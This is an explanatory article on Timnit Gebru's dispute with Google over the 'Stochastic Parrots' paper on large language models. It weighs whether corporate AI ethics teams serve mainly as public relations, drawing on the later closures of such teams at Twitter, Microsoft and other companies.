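# Timnit Gebru's Departure from Google and the Claim That Corporate AI Ethics Research Is Public Relations

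## What happened between Google and Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence can harm people, especially through racial and gender bias. She worked at Google from September 2018 to December 2020 and led its Ethical AI team of about a dozen researchers with Margaret Mitchell. She left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Many researchers and journalists took the episode as evidence that technology companies employ ethics researchers for the sake of their reputation and will not let those researchers hold them to account. How well the episode supports that claim depends largely on who asked for what, and when.

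### Gebru and the Ethical AI team

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, left Ethiopia as a teenager when it went to war with Eritrea, and came to the United States as a refugee. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford, designed audio circuits at Apple, and then earned a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. She was already known for her own work when Google hired her. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

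One of the companies in that test was Microsoft, which employed Gebru at the time. According to WIRED's long report on the affair, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a product manager questioned her about the study, but the company didn't pursue the matter further. Microsoft's research lab even promoted the New York Times coverage on its homepage.

Mitchell had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017. The team mainly researched the social effects of AI, but Mitchell also wanted it to shape Google's products, and occasionally it did. Google's other groups working on what it called responsible AI were more closely tied to the company's business priorities. The Ethical AI team ranged more widely, and its leaders persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.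 Mitchell and Gebru both reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab. In 2020 Bengio reported to Megan Kacholia, and Jeff Dean headed all of Google's research.

Gebru's relations with management were uneasy well before the paper. Two months after arriving, she joined the worldwide staff walkout over Google's treatment of women, and she and Mitchell later raised the subject with Dean in person. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm." Gebru felt that as a Black woman she had to be outspoken.

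### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In October 2019 Dean and two vice presidents invited journalists to Google's headquarters to see BERT, a large language model that the company had added to its search engine to better understand long queries. When a reporter asked whether the advertising team used it too, one of the executives answered, "I'm sure they must be applying it." Schwab (2021) reported in *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that by early 2021 such models played a part in almost every English query on Google. Search brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. A paper on the dangers of large language models therefore concerned technology already at work in Google's main product.

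Gebru began the paper in September 2020, when she and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology without inviting anyone from their team. Gebru wrote to Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asking whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more of her Google colleagues. The paper surveys other people's findings and reports no new experiments. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained for *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* had 128 references.

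*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the paper, makes four main criticisms, the first of which concerns the carbon emissions and expense of training large models. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, with an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That was an extreme case, as a single training run of a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. With the same search method, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score cost about $150,000 in extra computing. The paper also notes that people in the Maldives and Sudan bear the damage from a changing climate, while the largest models serve speakers of English.

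They next argue that the training data is too large for anyone to document and that size alone does not make it representative. The text used to train GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make a dataset even less representative. The engineers who built one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so lost pages written by and for LGBTQ people. A fixed dataset also preserves the attitudes of the time when it was collected. Bender and colleagues call the problem of datasets too large to document "documentation debt," and argue that it leaves nobody able to trace a harm back to its source. They recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more data than that budget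 covers.

The third criticism concerns wasted research effort. BERT and its successors were setting record scores on tests of language understanding, and researchers had rushed to measure them. About 26% of papers in a sample from the field's main conferences since 2018 cited BERT. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that those scores showed skill with the form of language but no grasp of its meaning, because the training data contain only form. This is the most theoretical part of the paper, and it relies on an argument that Bender had published earlier with a colleague. If it is right, researchers chasing scores lost time they could have spent on other approaches, including ones that work with small, well-chosen datasets.

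The last criticism gave the paper its title. The authors write that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probability "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." Readers supply the meaning out of habit and take the result for something a person meant. The harms the authors list range from text that repeats slurs and stereotypes to cheap propaganda for extremist recruiters. They also describe a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them."

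Mitchell expected readers to find all this boring, and an academic who saw the submitted draft called it "middle of the road."

### From approval to dismissal

Gebru told Google's communications department and Dean about the paper, and Dean replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it." On 7 October she submitted the draft for internal review, and it was approved the next day, according to Vice. The authors then sent it to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic meeting on the social effects of computing. Dean later objected that a day's notice was too short and that the draft ignored relevant research. That year Google had also introduced the sensitive topics review, an extra check for papers on listed subjects. Gebru, meanwhile, was waiting for comments from the public relations and policy staff, and by her account, in two months they sent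 her only requests for updates.

In late November, Gebru received an invitation to a video meeting about two and a half hours before it began. In the meeting, Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

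Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no specific edits. Its anonymous writers complained that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they said Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. On 27 November Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia emailed again, asking for confirmation that either the paper would be withdrawn from the conference or the Google employees' names would be removed from it.

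Gebru sent two emails the next day. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave once she had made sure that her team would not suffer too much.

The other went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text. Much of the email is about hiring. Gebru wrote that women made up about 14% of the organization's new hires that year, while Bengio had hired 39% women with no incentive to do so. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn’t make a difference." She described the order to retract the paper without saying what the paper was about, and accused the company of "silencing marginalized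 voices." She also suggested seeking outside pressure, and gave the Congressional Black Caucus as an example of a body that had influenced technology companies before.

Gebru was on a road trip when she received Kacholia's answer on the night of Wednesday 2 December. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager." Gebru announced on Twitter that night that Google had fired her.

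### Resignation or firing

Dean gave Google's version to his staff the next morning, in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that Gebru had demanded the identity of every person he and Kacholia had consulted, along with their exact feedback, and had said that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date." He concluded, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

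Gebru denies that she resigned. She says she had asked to discuss "a last date" after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. Her manager, Bengio, seems to have been surprised too. Vice reported that he knew of no resignation.

The two accounts are closer than the dispute over whether Gebru resigned or was fired suggests. Both sides accept that Google asked her to withdraw the paper, as Kahn (2020) noted at the time in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. They also agree that she set conditions for staying, that Google rejected them, and that Google chose the date she left. Google's account has some support, since Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving in writing and would probably have left within months if nobody had hurried her.

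But "resignation" poorly describes what Kacholia did. She cited Gebru's conduct on the mailing list as a reason for ending the job immediately, and an employer who is merely accepting a resignation does not need such a reason. Vice also pointed to California law, under which a worker who gives notice for a future date and is then dismissed immediately counts as fired. The rule does not fit perfectly, because Gebru had offered to agree on a date and had not yet named one. That hardly helps Google, though, because an offer to leave without a date is even less of a resignation than one with a date.

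### The aftermath

Google Walkout for Real Change, the staff group behind the 2018 walkout, organized an open letter supporting Gebru. The signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and asked Google Research for "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom." By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people had signed, nearly 600 of them Google employees, according to Kahn. The latest count is roughly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters. Two weeks after Gebru's exit, the remaining members of her team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to demand an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Nine Democrats in Congress also sent him questions.

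Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* records that the conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru lost her job. The authors presented it on 10 March 2021, with only four of the original seven names on it. Gebru gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had co-founded for Black researchers in the field, and Mitchell appeared under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether." Bender (2021) credited the other three in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lecture slides from that September: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The conference's organizers suspended Google as a sponsor.

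Mitchell had lost her job by then. After Gebru left, she criticized Google publicly and wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems, saying she had set off a security alarm, and on 19 February it fired her. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) quotes a company statement that cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees." Mitchell's lawyers replied in a press release that she was fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google." The two statements could both be true, since Google described what she had done with its files and her lawyers described what she had been saying in the months before. Kahn's *Google fires another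 co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, of which Mitchell was a member, said during her suspension that it was "concerned" about retaliation.

On the day it fired Mitchell, Google also told staff that it had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit, but it did not disclose the findings. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote in a memo that Axios obtained and quoted in *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). "And for that, I am sorry." He did not apologize for the decision itself, and a Bloomberg report on NDTV's site noted that he did not apologize to Gebru directly. Under new policies set out in the memo, Google would tie pay for vice presidents and above partly to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research, and adopt new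 procedures for sensitive departures. Earlier that week, it had put Marian Croak, a senior engineering executive, in charge of all its responsible AI work, including what was left of the Ethical AI team.

Bengio resigned on 6 April 2021, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). He then went to Apple. Gebru launched the independent Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Kacholia's email.

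## The argument critics drew, and whether Google was protecting its reputation

Before Gebru's dispute with Google, critics already suspected technology companies of "ethics washing", which means adopting the language or institutions of ethics to reduce public scrutiny or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. To these critics, Gebru's case seemed to show a company doing this. Whether it did depends on Google's motives, and the evidence of those motives is clearer for the order to retract the paper than for the decision to dismiss her.

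### Ethics washing before 2020

In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, written over nine months by a group of 52 experts that included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. AlgorithmWatch, in *No red lines*, blamed industry for the absence of red lines, or uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out entirely. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, was also disappointed, as he wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

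The same month, Metzinger told a conference of university leaders that companies were cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid…policymaking and regulation," according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He also criticized the Technical University of Munich for taking $7.5 million from Facebook to found a center for AI ethics. The center's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it owed Facebook nothing and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome," whatever one thinks of a company's motives. The term ethics washing tends to conflate a company's motives with the results of the research it funds, but research paid for out of pure self-interest can still do some good.

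Green (2021) later set out the academic case at length in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. He argues that companies' ethical principles are too abstract to guide decisions, that their oversight boards lack the authority to veto projects, and that engineers who protest often resign or are replaced while the company carries on. He also notes that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have told investors that products people consider unethical could hurt them financially. That risk gives both companies a reason to look ethical and some reason to fix a product before anyone complains.

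Metzinger made the charge against an expert group and a university center. After Gebru's departure, critics extended it to in-house ethics teams, the employees a technology company pays to study or reduce the social harms of its own products.

### What critics concluded from Gebru's case

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of New York University's AI Now Institute, had left Google in 2019 after clashing with management over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract. Within days of Gebru's exit, she said that Google had fired Gebru for pushing "too hard on the issues she was hired to advocate for," a remark quoted in Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground*. Later that month, she and Alex Hanna argued more generally in WIRED's *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* that "corporate-funded research can never be divorced from the realities of power," however sincere a company's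 promises. They wanted unions for technology workers, regulation, and independent research, perhaps funded by a tax on the companies. In June 2021, Whittaker told Simonite that Google's message to anyone who wanted to do critical research was, "We're not going to tolerate it."

Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had encouraged to stay in the field, said people had once hoped that technology companies would partly regulate themselves. She said everyone now knew that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside," because there is a limit to how much an insider can protect people.

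Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, who also studies AI's social effects, refused a $60,000 Google grant in protest. When he applied for it in December 2020, he had considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do. In his view, the big companies embraced AI ethics to get ahead of regulators and public criticism. As the research matured and raised bigger questions, the companies "became less able to coexist with internal critical research." The head of an ethical AI team at another technology company agreed with him. Stark's account is more interesting than the simple accusation that the research was public relations, because in his account the companies wanted good publicity but also got real research, which they then resisted.

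Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google, made the argument most bluntly. She told Axios that researchers on Silicon Valley salaries are paid to let a company use their names for "brand/PR purposes" and censor their work arbitrarily. Axios took the milder view that companies shouldn't be surprised when the ethicists they hire find problems, but that those ethicists can't realistically expect the freedom they would have at a university.

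Gebru herself was more cautious at first. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) two weeks after her dismissal, she said she did not think technology companies should have no AI ethics research. She wanted more independent research, outside oversight of companies, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. She warned that without these, ethics researchers risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, which hides a problem without changing anything.

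Gebru spoke more harshly the following year. "The moment you push a little hard, you're out," she told a conference at MIT, Brown reported in *Ex-Google researcher*. She said that anyone who survived in such a job had perhaps not touched anything the company found important, and that papers from companies that censor research "end up being more like propaganda." Even then she did not argue against working for them. In June 2026 she told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that research in her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that the funding had to come from somewhere other than corporations or the military. That October, after she had won a Right Livelihood Award, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quoted her as saying that AI executives lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Her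 memoir is subtitled *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, according to *Deep Unlearning*, Verso's page for the book. But her 2026 remarks are about the industry and its money, and she did not take back what she had said in 2020 about ethics teams.

### The argument in three premises

Taken together, these statements amount to an argument with three premises.

1. Google stopped the paper and removed its author because the findings threatened its business or its image.
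2. Companies tolerate ethics research only while it is harmless to them.
3. Google is typical of the companies that employ ethics researchers.

Critics concluded that in-house ethics research serves a company's reputation and does not provide accountability. Accountability in this sense requires a company to answer to people who can find out what it did and make it change course.

This conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that ethics teams exist for publicity and change nothing that matters, and Yeung comes close to that view. The weak version is that they can do useful work but cannot hold their employer to account when its interests are at stake. Raji said roughly this, as did Gebru in 2020. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Green and Pham (2021) describe legal scholar Elettra Bietti's attempt to find a middle ground between "ethics-washing" and "ethics-bashing,"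 and the weak version falls somewhere within it.

The three premises, if true, support only the weak version. A company that blocks research that hurts it might still let its ethicists fix many of the problems with its products. The strong version also requires showing that the work companies do permit is trivial.

### Signs that Google was protecting its image

Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) provides the best documentary evidence for the first premise. It was published three weeks after Gebru's exit and drew on internal messages and interviews with researchers. Google already checked papers for trade secrets and similar problems. The sensitive topics review, which three employees said began in June 2020, also required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. There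 were dozens of these, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues."

Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The clearest concerned a paper on recommender systems, the software that picks what a person sees next on a service such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that they needn't hide from "the real challenges." In the draft, the authors had raised concerns that the technology can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the published version, they wrote that it can promote "accurate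 information, fairness, and diversity of content." They also removed every reference to Google products. The published paper did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

The other two papers changed less. In one, the authors softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. The other showed that an AI system can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the material used to build it, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law.

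Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email about company lawyers' changes to a paper involving large language models. According to Simonite, he wrote that the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology, and he compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in." Given the subject and timing, this was probably the Harry Potter paper, so it is safer not to count his complaint as a fourth case. His email does add a named researcher to an account that otherwise relies heavily on anonymous ones.

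Google's reviewers evidently cared how research made the company look, but this is weaker evidence about the Stochastic Parrots paper, because Reuters could not establish that it went through the sensitive topics review. The papers in all three of Reuters' cases also came out after changes, and Gebru expected the same treatment. She said that public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's results before, and she kept asking what they wanted her to add or remove. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors could usually work through managers' objections, so something about this paper or this author was different.

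Google may have objected to the paper because its subject was close to the company's main source of income. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came nearer to "search and ads." Google already used large language models in search.

Kacholia was prepared to settle for taking the Google employees' names off the paper. Removing names would not have improved the paper's quality, and it left the findings free to appear, as they did in March 2021. Google wanted the paper not to appear as its work, so it isn't quite right to say that the company stopped the paper. A manager worried about careless scholarship under the company's name could have done the same, but that too would have been a worry about reputation. It remains unclear whether Google objected to the paper's quality or to its message.

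### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean said Google's objection was to the paper's quality. In the email to his staff that Platformer published, he wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He wrote that a team from several parts of the company then reviewed the paper and found that it fell short of Google's standard. According to Dean, the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later research that had made them much more efficient, and it raised concerns about bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it.

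The complaint about lateness explains why the review came after submission, but not why Google ordered the paper withdrawn. Dean acknowledged that someone at Google had approved the paper. Kacholia's ultimatum came more than a month after that approval, with a deadline that Gebru wrote had nothing to do with the conference's schedule.

Dean's complaint about missing research deserves more weight. The paper is a survey, and a survey that lists a technology's harms but omits attempts to reduce them will make the technology look worse than it is. But many AI researchers found the complaint a strange reason for what followed, since authors normally respond to missing citations by adding them. The gap on energy was in section three of the paper's eight sections, and Dean brought it up so often that colleagues joked about it.

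According to Gebru, she and her co-authors had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, including people who build large language models and people likely to disagree with it, and were still planning revisions. The conference's reviewers then accepted the paper. Their decision doesn't prove that Dean was wrong about the omissions, but it makes the omissions a poor explanation for Google's refusal to discuss a revision. If Google had wanted a better-balanced paper, it could have sent Gebru the list of faults and asked her to fix them.

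The evidence about the paper therefore supports the critics. Google most likely wanted its name off the work at least partly because of the paper's claims about a technology the company was selling.

### Other reasons for dismissing Gebru

It is harder to say why Google removed Gebru as well. Dean cited her ultimatum, and few employers would agree to name a paper's internal reviewers under threat of resignation. Academic journals also keep reviewers anonymous, although they let authors read the reviews. Google said managers withheld their comments partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

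Kacholia cited Gebru's email to the women's mailing list when she ended Gebru's employment. Dean told staff he felt bad that hundreds of them had received a message telling them to stop work on diversity programs, and he asked them to continue. The email followed two years of conflict. Before Google made Gebru a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of his superiors, whether she knew that she could be fired for things. On another occasion, she and a colleague warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. When the researcher's lawyers later accused the two women of defamation, Google's lawyers advised them to find their own lawyers. They did, and their lawyers warned Google that it had a duty to represent the women.

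Gebru herself said in the 2020 interview, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper." In 2026 she wrote on her Mastodon profile that Google had fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and for raising awareness of workplace discrimination. Shorter accounts often omit the second reason, as does the introduction to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview with her. If complaints about discrimination were the deciding factor, Google may have behaved just as badly, but the case is weaker evidence of what happens to ethics research.

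Some people at Google suspected a turf war. Other groups working on responsible AI had closer ties to product teams and may have felt that Gebru and her coauthors were encroaching on their work. Two of those groups had attended the September meeting on language models, to which the Ethical AI team wasn't invited. Gebru suspected particular vice presidents, and said that senior people in Google's cloud business had supported her work. A turf war would not clear Google, because an ethics team that its better-connected rivals can silence isn't independent. But it would mean that the decision may have come from a few managers with various grudges rather than from a company with the single purpose of protecting its image.

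After months of reporting, Simonite could not establish who decided to quash the paper, what their reasons were, or why Gebru's resistance led to such a sudden dismissal. A less combative author would probably have kept her job and might have published a softened version of the paper. This counts against the first premise as critics state it, because it makes Gebru's conduct part of the cause. But it is hardly reassuring about ethics research at Google, since nobody outside the company would have heard about the softening.

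The dismissal also did Google's reputation a great deal of harm. The conference that accepted the paper had grown partly out of a 2016 workshop on fairness in machine learning, and Google had been one of the workshop's only two corporate sponsors. After the dismissal, the conference's organizers suspended Google's sponsorship, and some academics gave up the company's events and money. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit." But this harm is weak evidence about Google's motive, because the company may have misjudged the response. "They probably thought I'd be super quiet about it," Gebru said.

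### Would a team kept for publicity have written this paper?

The paper's existence counts against the strong version of the claim, that corporate AI ethics research is only public relations. A company that wanted only good publicity could have hired less outspoken researchers. Google hired two well-known critics and approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google coauthors, and Dean welcomed this paper when Gebru first told him about it.

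Critics can reply that quieter researchers would have done less for Google's reputation. Quartz observed that part of Google's good name in AI ethics came from employing scholars like Gebru and apparently letting them publish as they pleased. Google also made use of that reputation. When a reporter asked at the BERT presentation in October 2019 whether the system would pick up sexist patterns of speech, Dean answered that Google examined such problems in its product launches and its research, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. A year later, Mitchell, Gebru and their coauthors wrote a paper about that problem, and Google would not put its name on it.

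This reply answers the question of motive well, and it also explains how sincere researchers can serve a company's publicity without meaning to. But it makes the accusation almost impossible to disprove. If publishing criticism counts as public relations and suppressing it counts as proof of bad faith, nothing Google could have done with the paper would have counted in its favor. The strong version of the accusation has to rest on what ethics teams fail to change, because their motives and publications are consistent with the accusation being either true or false.

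Mitchell tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google could police itself. If the team existed for publicity, this was a strong reason to publish, but the executives rejected it. They seem to have cared more about the reputation of large language models than about Google's reputation for ethics, as the weak version of the claim would predict.

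## Whether the closing of other ethics teams shows the same thing

Gebru's dismissal shows at most how Google behaved. To generalize from it to the industry, critics need their third premise, that Google is typical. They usually support it by listing ethics teams that other companies have closed since. The best-known cases are Twitter and Microsoft, which each closed a team outright and dismissed people, whereas most of the other companies on the list moved their staff elsewhere.

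### Twitter

Twitter set up its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in 2021, within months of Gebru's dismissal, to audit the company's algorithms for unintended harm and bias. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, directed the team, which Gizmodo (2022) called unique because it sought out respected researchers who had openly criticized big technology companies. Under the old management, Twitter acted on at least one of the team's findings by dropping an automatic photo-cropping tool.

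Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and the team had spent the preceding weeks preparing for the worst. Six former employees described those weeks to WIRED, and Syme relayed their account in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*. One of them said, "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed." Three weeks before the takeover, the team posted *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) on an open-access site, so it did not have to wait for peer review. The paper examines a model that Twitter used to score every tweet in English for "marginal" abuse, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules on abuse and hate. It studies the model's errors to find out what kinds of posts were penalized too heavily. Several more papers on misinformation and algorithms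 came out around the time of the takeover.

According to The Quint, Chowdhury said that Twitter had put the team's projects on hold until the sale went through. She said they included research on political bias that might have kept the company from unfairly penalizing some viewpoints.

The layoffs began on the evening of Thursday 3 November, about a week after Musk took charge, and Chowdhury was among the first locked out of her email. Kristian Lum, another member, wrote that Twitter had let go "the entire META team minus one," using the team's acronym. The remaining member quit later that month. Twitter also disbanded its human rights team, and according to reports at the time, about half of its roughly 7,500 employees were expected to lose their jobs. The company told staff it was cutting its workforce "to place Twitter on a healthy path."

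The stated cause was cost. Musk was cutting costs everywhere, and he wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on infrastructure. That explains why Twitter dismissed so many people, but not why it dismissed nearly everyone on this team while keeping about half the company. Somebody must have decided that Twitter could do without this kind of work. Chowdhury had feared this. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was a fellow, quotes her as saying that people mistake the work of ethics teams for "part of some like, woke liberal agenda" when it is scientific. That misconception may well be why Twitter cut the team, but she was describing her worries about the new leadership, and nobody at Twitter has confirmed it.

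Nothing in these accounts suggests that Musk wanted to suppress a particular finding. The managers who had received the team's criticisms kept it, and Musk closed it a week after buying the company. That makes Twitter a poor comparison for Google, where managers who had hired Gebru and approved her earlier papers objected to one of her papers.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the fullest account of its closing. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles, and the ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply them. Where no rules existed, the team wrote them, according to a former employee. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined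 the harms a product might cause. By 2022 it was studying the risks of building OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products.

In October 2022 a reorganization left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained why in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed," so much of the team would go to other parts of the company. One employee asked him to reconsider, and spoke of the harm Microsoft had already done to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same." He assured the staff that the team was not going away but "evolving," as more of its work passed to the groups that build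 the products.

Most of the members did get other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team were too few to carry out their plans, and on 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that the company was eliminating the team after all. The decision was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

Montgomery's remarks are better evidence of motive than anything a company has told the press about these closures. He was speaking privately to the people affected, and he had no obvious reason to invent pressure from his own superiors. However, he was explaining the October transfers. By the time the team was closed in March, Microsoft was laying off staff across the company, and a team that had already lost three-quarters of its people was easy to cut. He also didn't complain about anything the team had found. He wanted the models shipped quickly, and the people who might have slowed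 them down were more useful to him elsewhere.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

One document records a warning from the team and roughly what became of it. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. The researchers had found that an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, were enough to produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works." They warned of damage to the artists' brands and of "negative PR to Microsoft" once artists complained, and wanted the company to act "before it damages Microsoft's brand." They proposed that Microsoft block users from entering living artists' names and create a marketplace to sell the work of any artist whose name somebody searched for.

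Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both may be true, since the company could have made other changes.

The researchers raised moral objections in the memo as well as concerns about the brand, so its language doesn't by itself prove the critics right. They called it "ethically suspect" to tell users that they fully owned an image that copied someone else's work, and they noted that few artists had probably agreed to let their pictures be used as training data. They may have stressed the brand because they expected executives to listen to that argument, much as Mitchell had told Google's executives that publishing the Stochastic Parrots paper would help the company's case for policing itself. If Microsoft kept the team to protect its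 image, the memo was the kind of advice it was paying for, yet by the employees' account the company adopted neither of the proposed remedies.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft replied that it had reorganized the work without reducing it. The Office of Responsible AI remained, and a spokesperson told Meyer (*Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, 2023) that the office had grown and that it reviewed sensitive uses of the technology. The company said that over six years it had also added people to its product teams to make sure those teams followed its principles. It told Bove (*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, 2023) that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics.

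These figures deserve some weight, because they mean that the ethics and society team was a small part of the total even at its peak. But they don't fully rebut the complaint. The total could have grown over six years and still fallen since 2020, and Microsoft gave no yearly numbers. Ethicists in product teams also do a different job. They can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, but they usually answer to a manager whose job is to ship the product. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years earlier and believed its efforts were sincere. She told Meyer that the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without a team at the center.

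### Teams that companies moved or split up

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022. It told Bove that most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Meta dispersed a separate Responsible AI unit in a similar way that year. Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, in March 2023 during wider job cuts. The Financial Times reported that Google had also cut some responsible AI jobs, but a Google spokesperson called this "inaccurate."

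Google has reorganized such work twice since then. Its Responsible Innovation team lost its leader and faced restructuring in 2024, according to *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*, a blog post by the software vendor HyScaler. That year Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, and put other responsibility teams under Trust and Safety. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the Responsible AI teams moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled."

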